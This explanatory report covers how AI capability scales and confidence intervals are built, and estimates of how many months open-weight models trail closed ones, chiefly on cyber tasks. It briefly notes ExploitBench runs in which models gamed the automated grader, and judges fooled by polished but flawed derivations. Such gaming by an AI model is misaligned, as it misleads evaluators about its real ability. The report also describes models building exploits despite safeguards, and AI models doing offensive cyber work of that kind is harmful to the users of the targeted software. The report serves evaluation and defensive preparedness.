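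If a benchmark has two tasks, with difficulties of −2 and +2, a model with an ability of 0 has an 88% chance of solving the easy task and a 12% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 50%. When its ability rises to 1, the chances rise to 95% and 27%, for an average of 61%. On a single task with a difficulty of 0, the same improvement would raise the chance from 50% to 73%. The two-task average rises less because the easy task leaves little room for improvement and the model still fails the hard one most of the time.

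A reader therefore cannot recover CAISI's estimates by applying the odds formula to its benchmark percentages. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%. If those were the chances of solving a single task, they would imply a gap of about 287 points, not the 460 CAISI estimated. The same calculation gives gaps of 48 to 262 points for the other five benchmarks outside mathematics. Mixed difficulty explains at least part of the shortfall. The assumption that one number describes each model could also contribute, since GPT-5.5's advantage may be larger on some kinds of task than on others.

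The formula describes tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench (CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another) and ExploitBench both give partial credit. CAISI does not explain in its two appendices how it handles these scores in the fit.

### How the weights affect the order

In its May report, CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. If only the benchmarks in the main results table counted, the single cyber benchmark would carry 20% of the total weight and each of the three mathematics benchmarks 6.7%. Each of the 30 questions in OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test, would then count about three times as much as each of the 285 hacking puzzles in the cyber benchmark. The fit also includes older benchmarks,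 which change these shares somewhat.

Without weights, the benchmarks with the most tasks would dominate, which can change which model ranks first. In CAISI's cyber results from July, GPT-5.5 led on the 285 hacking puzzles, by 70.5% to 65.6%, and Mythos Preview led on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, by 57.2% to 40.7%. Mythos Preview leads by 61.4% to 55.6% if both benchmarks count equally, but GPT-5.5 leads by 66.8% to 64.5% if every task counts equally.

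Both orders are reasonable. Weighting each benchmark equally treats puzzle-solving and exploit development as equally important, regardless of how many tasks test each. Weighting each task equally makes the result depend on how many tasks each benchmark's designers wrote. Someone worried mainly about browser exploits might reasonably choose a third set of weights.

Some rankings depend more than others on how the benchmarks are weighted. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but worse on cyber, software engineering and abstract reasoning, so a large enough weight on mathematics would put it ahead. It is hard to find weights that would put GPT-5.4 mini above DeepSeek, because DeepSeek scored at least as high, to the nearest percentage point, on every benchmark that both models completed.

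Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero, so the choice of benchmarks affects the result just as the weighting does. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but close to the older GPT-5 on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen benchmarks because DeepSeek's model did badly on them. Another evaluator could still commit in advance to a different set and get a different answer.

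### Allowing for guesses and for sharper tasks

CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well. Other versions of IRT drop some of its assumptions.

One adjustment deals with guessing. A model that knows nothing about biology will still get about 25% on questions with four options, whereas the one-parameter formula lets the chance of success fall towards zero. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

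probability of success = c + (1 − c) × (the logistic curve)

With the guessing floor c at 25%, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The floor hardly affects comparisons between strong models. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. If those scores were the models' chances of answering a single question correctly, the gap between them would be about 170 points without the floor and 175 with it. For two weak models that score 30% and 26%, the floor widens the gap from about 35 points to almost 290. Those scores are only 5 percentage points and 1 percentage point above guessing, so a few lucky answers could account for the difference. The floor therefore matters more for small open-weight models than for the leading ones.

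The third parameter, which the two-parameter model also has, is discrimination, which measures how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. It multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so a high value makes the curve steep. If discrimination varies between tasks, the same lead in ability multiplies the odds by different amounts on different tasks. The rule that 400 points means ten times the odds therefore depends on CAISI giving all tasks the same discrimination.

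More flexible IRT models need more data because they have more parameters to estimate. Their results can also be harder to explain. Under a two-parameter model, two AI models that solve the same number of tasks can get different ability estimates, because tasks with high discrimination count for more. Evaluators can also use related methods instead of IRT. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in guidance for NIST, use generalised linear mixed models, a broader family of statistical models that can also estimate each question's difficulty.

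### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The best-known public scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method the index now uses, which fits a logistic curve to scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single tasks. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope works like a discrimination parameter and depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

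Because the researchers worked with whole benchmarks, they could use results that other organisations had published. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To keep the models well linked, they left out any with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. However, the outside scores often come from different scaffolds. CAISI's scale covers fewer models, but CAISI controlled the scaffolds and token budgets.

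Adding slopes makes the scale's unit arbitrary as well as its zero, because halving every gap in capability and doubling every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. The 2025 paper fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Because Epoch fixes these two models' positions, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

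An example from Epoch shows how much slopes matter. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Its odds roughly double on WeirdML and increase about eightfold on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is harder therefore depends on the model's ECI, with ARC-AGI harder at 140 and WeirdML harder at 150.

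Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected benchmark scores. The conversion is more accurate for some developers' models than for others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the developers had focused on different skills. Two models with the same ECI could therefore differ considerably on cyber tasks.

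### Placing models after saturation

All these methods need tasks that some models solve and others fail. A task that every model solves can't be used to measure the gaps between them. This is already a problem for part of CAISI's scale, because the four models in its May report scored between 90% and 100% on all three mathematics benchmarks. The usual solution is to write harder tasks, but that takes time and money.

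*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, tests whether transcripts, the full records of each attempt, can show which of two models is more capable when both solve the same puzzle. One model may go straight to the flaw, for example, while the other tries twenty things first.

The best method in the study uses a language model as a judge. The judge compares transcripts from two models that solved the same task correctly and picks the model that seems more capable. It is given each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. The researchers converted these choices into ability estimates by first having the judge compare reference models of known ability, which showed how strongly its preferences track real differences.

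Suppose the judge's choices between reference models two units of ability apart typically give log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of 1, or 0.5 per unit. If the judge prefers a new model to one of the reference models in 73 of 100 comparisons, the researchers would add 1 to both the wins and the losses to avoid extreme values, giving odds of 74 to 28 and log-odds of 0.97. Dividing by 0.5 places the new model about 1.9 units above that reference model. For the final estimate, the researchers combine many such comparisons, give more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more reliable, and adjust the result slightly towards the average of the reference models.

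To test the method, the researchers simulated saturated benchmarks by giving the judge only tasks that the three best reference models had all solved. They then checked its estimates against abilities measured on harder tasks. They measured those abilities using item response theory (IRT) with a guessing floor, and kept each task's difficulty fixed so that models from different periods stayed on one scale. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model matched the average reference model.

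This is a substantial improvement, but it is not precise enough to rank models of similar ability. The squared error of 0.26, which was the same for cyber tasks alone, corresponds to a typical error of about half a unit. On the study's cyber scale, GLM-5.2 has an ability of 1.73 and Kimi K2.6 has 1.49, so the typical error is about twice the gap between them.

The method can also fail badly on new types of model. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the squared error by only about half. Evaluators most need reliable estimates for new types of model, but the reference models may be a poor guide to them.

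The judges may also reward the appearance of skill. In a physics example from the study, both models answered correctly, but the judge preferred GLM-5.2 because it gave a fuller derivation, and missed a false statement in that derivation about the sum of two squares. A developer might therefore raise its model's rating by training it to write elaborate explanations, without making it more capable, although the study did not test this.

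Comparing open and closed models is even harder because companies often hide their closed models' reasoning. On cyber tasks, removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75. The method did beat the simple assumption for all six closed models the researchers tested with hidden reasoning, but that test covered only coding tasks.

### What a point is worth

If the formula holds, a model that leads another by 460 points on CAISI's scale has about 14 times the odds of succeeding at the same task. This doesn't mean that it is 14 times as dangerous. A model at 1260 also isn't "58% more capable" than one at 800, because moving the scale's zero point would change that percentage without changing any prediction.

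The scale also depends on the tasks used to build it. Cyber tasks make up only a fifth of the weight in CAISI's overall estimates for May, and none of the benchmarks in the main results table measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale to cyber benchmarks alone, which is more relevant to cyberattacks but still measures relative success on puzzles and exploits.

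How much a given lead matters depends on how many steps of an attack must succeed and how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each as hard as a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and a single failure ends it. If the steps are independent, DeepSeek would complete the attack about once in 1,000 attempts, while GPT-5.5, which leads by 460 points, would complete it about half the time. If the attack instead had only one such step and the attacker could try it ten times without being noticed, DeepSeek would succeed 99.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5's lead would make almost no difference.

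## Turning scores into months behind the frontier

A lead of 460 points means little to most readers, so evaluators often convert scores into time. CAISI, for example, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. This figure is a capability lag, the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a frontier model with about the same score. Evaluators can look for one earlier model with a similar score, or fit a line through many frontier models' scores and read a date from it.

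### Matching a model with an earlier one

To match models, an evaluator finds an earlier frontier model that scored about the same as the new one and counts the time between their releases. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the lag is about six months.

Exact matches are rare, and the answer can depend on which neighbouring model the evaluator picks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives these scores for three closed models:

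| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | 148.7 | 1.1 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5's release, and about five counting from Gemini 3 Pro's. Evaluators compare new models only with models that were at the frontier, because weaker ones can make the lag look too short. Counting from GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that scored well below the best closed models of its time, would give a lag of one month.

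*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the gap in scores is large, if closed models have just improved quickly.

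Epoch AI's general estimate allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

The researchers defined "significantly better" by drawing many random samples from their benchmark scores and recalculating the index each time. An open model counted as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient because a model can pass it while probably still being weaker. When the researchers instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, using the same scores.

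Counting the lag day by day, as Epoch does, also gives different results from subtracting release dates. If no developer releases a better open-weight model for two months, the daily lag grows by two months, while the lag calculated at the last model's release stays the same.

### Reading the gap from a trend line

In the other method, the evaluator plots many frontier models' scores against their release dates, fits a straight line, and finds the date at which the line reaches the new model's score. The lag is the time from that date to the new model's release. If the evaluator also fits a line to the models that are behind, the horizontal distance between the two lines gives a typical lag for that group.

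CAISI counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800 points, was a frontier model for China when it came out. GPT-5.4 mini, at 749, was not a frontier model for the United States, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 999.

CAISI finds that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. This is a gap between countries, not strictly between closed and open models. The two comparisons overlap a great deal because China's leading models are mostly open-weight, but Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen3-Max private, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American open-weight model.

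CAISI fits its lines by least squares, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the models' scores. It starts with OpenAI's o1 because that is when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a line that mixed the two periods would be too flat for recent models.

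A slope also lets a reader convert a gap in scores into time. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The 90% confidence interval, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to roughly six to nine months. These lags are longer than Epoch's headline estimate of four months but close to the six months it found with the stricter matching rule.

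The shaded area around CAISI's trend line is a 95% Working–Hotelling confidence band. It is wide enough to contain the whole true line with 95% confidence, assuming the trend is straight and the usual statistical conditions hold. An ordinary 95% band is calculated separately for each date, so it misses part of the true line more than 5% of the time. If the fit used twelve models, the Working–Hotelling band would be about 29% wider than the ordinary one. CAISI rejects any straight line that leaves the band at any point.

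The band is narrowest around the average release date in the data and widens towards both ends, so the line is less certain at the recent end, where new models are compared with it. If the band there extended 100 points above and below a line rising by 50 points a month, a date read from the line could be off by about two months in either direction. The band covers only the uncertainty in the line itself, so a new model can fall outside it without breaking the trend.

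### UK AISI's study of July 2026

UK AISI used matching for its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

The models first attempted 70 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI left out the other 26 tasks in its set so it could compare the results with those of older models.

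GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released about four months earlier. This held at each of the four difficulty levels as well as on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), describing the same result in *Import AI 465*, places DeepSeek's model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of up to eight and a half months.

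UK AISI then ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model on cyber tasks even at release. DeepSeek's lag on the range was therefore at least seven months, and may have been much longer. UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months does not reflect this.

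UK AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, but treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The four- and five-month lags on the narrow tasks are clearly shorter than that, but the lags on the range are not. The evidence that the gap has narrowed therefore comes mainly from short tasks, and from only two models.

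Earlier data also showed longer lags on longer tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used outside data to measure how long it took an open model to match each closed one. The lag was four months on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months on tests by METR, a research organisation. METR's tests measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. UK AISI suggested that open models might struggle more with long tasks, or that developers behind the frontier might put more effort into popular benchmarks. The July results fit the first explanation but do not rule out the second.

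Some closed models have no open-weight match yet, so the time an open model takes to catch up with them can't be measured. An average that leaves them out will be too short, since the models that take longest to match are most likely to be missing. UK AISI marked these models separately on its charts.

### Why the estimates differ

Several other estimates cover the same models. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that its model trails the frontier by about three to six months, because it performs slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most recent estimate of the cyber lag, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), uses a version of Epoch's index for cyber capability, on which GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model.

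| Open-weight model | Source | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *DeepSeek-V4* | Developer's own comparison | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber range | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | About 6 |
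| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber capability | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber range | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

Most of these figures can be true together because they describe different models or different abilities. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro can be eight months behind the frontier overall and five months behind on short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 has a shorter lag than DeepSeek V4 Pro wherever the same evaluator tested both on the same kind of task, so the evaluators agree that GLM-5.2 is closer to the frontier.

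GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months does not show that Z.ai has fallen back since GLM-5.2, because Epoch's cyber index uses different tests from UK AISI's narrow tasks. Even on identical tests, an open-weight family can improve steadily and still fall further behind if closed models improve faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's work on the subject, gives lags of three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, about seven in September and six to seven in October. These figures don't show that the lag has doubled within a year, because they measure different things. The first two concern general capability, the September figure comes from a test of understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and the October figure concerns cyber capability.

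The two overall figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to reconcile, since both seem to measure the same thing. They differ mainly because they are based on different benchmarks. CAISI's figure is the better guide to general capability, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them are not public.

Other evidence also suggests that public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *how far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight. However, poor hosting may explain part of this difference. People who run private tests often use outside companies to serve open-weight models, and faults in those services lower the scores. Epoch AI also thinks its own general estimate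 may be too low, both because of the difference between public and private benchmarks and because closed developers do not always release their best models.

### How much an error in the score matters

To convert the 28-point margin on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 800 into months, a reader needs to know how quickly frontier scores were rising.

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, so DeepSeek's score of 800 can stand in for GPT-5's. GPT-5.5 scored 1260. OpenAI released the two GPT models about 8.5 months apart, so the average gain was 460 / 8.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points changes the lag by about half a month. If GPT-5's score has the same margin and the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference between the models is about 40 points, or three weeks.

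This is approximate because the frontier did not rise evenly. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, about six months after GPT-5. If it represents the frontier at that time, the frontier rose about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and about 103 points a month from then until GPT-5.5 came out in April. An error of 28 points equals about 25 days at the slower rate and about 8 days at the faster one.

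The choice of tasks can make a much larger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own benchmarks, the lag was eight months. That six-month difference is about twelve times the half-month effect of the stated error. For GLM-5.2, the lag is about two months shorter on CAISI's cyber scale than on its overall scale, and about two and a half months longer on UK AISI's range than on its narrow tasks.

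CAISI's 28-point margin covers the uncertainty in fitting the chosen results to the scale, but not the effect of choosing other benchmarks. A statement such as "eight months behind, give or take two weeks" would therefore be far too precise as a description of general capability.

### Lag as preparation time

UK AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have limited access to some of their strongest cyber models partly for this reason, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

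Some evidence suggests that early access helps. Mediafax reproduces a social media post about a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April 2026. The 13 firms disclosed about 120% more security flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the model.

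The lag is a poor guide to how much time defenders have, because it depends on when companies release their models. If Z.ai had finished GLM-5.2 in June but kept it private until August, the lag would have been two months longer for the same model. Axios reported that Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards. Measuring to the announcement instead of the planned release of the weights makes the lag half a month shorter, but users need the weights to remove the safeguards from their own copies.

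The closed model's release date can be misleading too. If only selected partners can use the model at first, a hospital or small company without access may have much less time to prepare than the published lag, or none.

The estimates also describe how long open-weight models took to match closed models in the past. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether future open-weight models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Open models might catch up quickly if those jumps came from methods that other developers can copy cheaply, but they could take much longer than seven months if the jumps required far more computing power.

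An even more sudden jump followed. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only an objective and had to do their own security research and build or repair tools to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

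The test had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. Even so, the difference between Sol and the Astra models is striking, and a trend line through gradually rising scores would not capture it. UK AISI reported results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can calculate an open-weight lag from them. The July study offers little support for a forecast made by adding four to seven months to the Astra models' release dates, because it measured how long open models took to match much weaker systems.

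The evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference on two other simulated networks, Mediafax reported in November 2026. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. Converting these percentages into a lag in months would require scores from older closed models on the same networks, to show when the frontier first reached 73%.

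Defenders also need time, because finding more flaws helps only once someone has fixed them and users have installed the fixes. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to them.

A published security fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but had not yet sent them to users. For a flaw like that, the time defenders have is the delay between when a fix is published and when users receive it, however far GLM-5.3 is behind the frontier.

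## How certain a difference between models is

Every estimate of lag starts from scores with some error. An evaluator who had picked other tasks, or run the same tasks again, would have got somewhat different scores. The grader may also have marked some attempts wrongly. When the evaluator converts scores to a common scale, errors in the estimated difficulty of the tasks carry over to the estimated abilities of the models, and a different statistical formula might give different abilities from the same results. Published error bars usually account only for the choice of tasks, the variation between runs, or both.

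### What a standard error covers

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive, or 112 puzzles, and CAISI reports the score as 39.3 ± 2.9. The 2.9 is a standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar puzzles would give. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, it comes from the binomial formula, where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks:

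standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) = 0.029

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 33.6% to 45.0%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh puzzles, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Many tests of AI agents are small. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 40 tasks for the hacking benchmark Cybench and 89 for Terminal-Bench, which covers system administration. If a model solves half the tasks, its score has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points on Cybench and 5.3 on Terminal-Bench.

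The binomial figure combines two kinds of luck, which tasks the benchmark's designers happened to write and how the model happened to perform on the day. Suppose a model always solves 20% of puzzles, solves another 40% on half of its attempts, and never solves the remaining 40%. Its average score is 40%. With 285 puzzles, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts at each puzzle | Error for these 285 puzzles | Error for all puzzles of this kind |
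|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 |

NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy (middle column) from generalized accuracy (right-hand column). Extra attempts at each puzzle soon remove most of the uncertainty about these particular puzzles, but they reduce uncertainty about hacking puzzles in general much less. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. One attempt at each of 350 similar tasks would be more informative about cyber ability in general.

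### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 ± 3.0 on the same puzzles, so its 95% interval runs from 42.6% to 54.2%. This overlaps with GLM-5.2's interval, but requiring no overlap is too strict a test of whether the models differ, because both scores would have to be wrong by a lot, in opposite directions, for the gap to disappear. The standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.8's lead is 1.0 to 17.2 points, which excludes zero.

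Even this calculation ignores useful information. Both models attempted the same puzzles, but it treats each model as if it had attempted its own random set. If the shared set happens to contain many hard puzzles, both scores fall, and the gap between them changes less than either score does.

Comparing results puzzle by puzzle makes use of this. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 187. The individual results might have looked like this:

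| | Mythos Preview solves | Mythos Preview fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 solves | 174 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 fails | 13 | 71 |

The models have the same result on 245 puzzles, which therefore provide no evidence about which is better. On the other 40, GPT-5.5 wins by 27 to 13. If b and c are the two numbers of wins and n is the total number of puzzles, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(40 − 14² / 285) / 285 = 0.022

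GPT-5.5's lead of 4.9 points then has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 9.2. If the interval were calculated from the two separate error bars, it would be −2.7 to 12.6, and it would be unclear which model was better at this kind of puzzle.

Pairing helps more when the models succeed and fail on the same puzzles more often. If the successes of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were unrelated, their results would differ on about 124 puzzles, and pairing would make no difference. Strong models usually have trouble with many of the same tasks, so pairing normally helps.

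The counts in the table are invented because CAISI published only the totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every task, which would let readers do this calculation themselves. The ExploitBench team already releases individual results with full transcripts, including failed runs.

### Tasks that succeed or fail together

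CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench. This error is less than a third of the error on CTF-Archive, although ExploitBench has only 41 tasks.

The likely reason is the partial credit. Each task has sixteen markers, or flags, which makes 656 results, and the binomial formula then gives an error of 1.6 points. Three runs of every task would make 1,968 results and reduce the error to 0.9. The formula also gives 1.1 for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which is the error CAISI reports for each of them. CAISI does not explain its calculation, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that CAISI counted every flag as an independent result.

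The flags are not independent. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder of increasingly powerful capabilities. A model that never reaches the faulty code is unlikely to win any of the later flags for that bug, so sixteen flags provide less information than sixteen separate tasks would.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If each task contributes m results and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho), the squared standard error grows by a factor of:

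1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 48 results per task (sixteen flags in each of three runs) and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 15.1, and the error on GLM-5.2's score would be about 3.6 points instead of 0.9. If a model always won either all of a bug's flags or none, there would in effect be only 41 results, and the error would be 6.4 points. The right error for a claim about other V8 bugs is probably between 0.9 and 6.4 points. A small error may be reasonable for a claim about these 41 bugs alone, because only the variation between runs counts.

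Ordinary question-and-answer tests show similar dependence. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They tried six structures for the abilities behind the scores, including one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. Under every structure, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the abilities could explain. IRT normally assumes there are no such links, so error bars from a standard fit to these benchmarks would be too narrow.

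### Errors in marking

According to Epoch AI, a program grades ExploitBench by fixed rules, so the same exploit always gets the same flags. This removes random differences between graders, but a model can still take advantage of a weakness in the rules. The published data include runs in which the model gamed the grader.

Tests with free-form answers often need a language model to grade them. CAISI uses one for FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad problems. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking such graders as exam boards check examiners, partly by testing whether their marking stays stable when the instructions are reworded. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites research in which different model graders gave different scores to the same set of answers.

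Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time would score 44%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 78%. The measured gap would be 34 points instead of 40. Adding thousands of questions would shrink the error bars but would not correct the gap.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much these errors matter when an evaluation is small. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. They called the evaluation preliminary, and they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were public.

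The institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place and adds that GLM-5.2, like Kimi K3, never achieved arbitrary code execution. This is the most serious outcome because it lets an attacker run any program on the target.

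| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The gap in code execution between Kimi K3 and the strongest models is too large to be due to chance. If the tasks are independent, two equally capable models have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a split as uneven as 20 successes out of 41 for one and none for the other.

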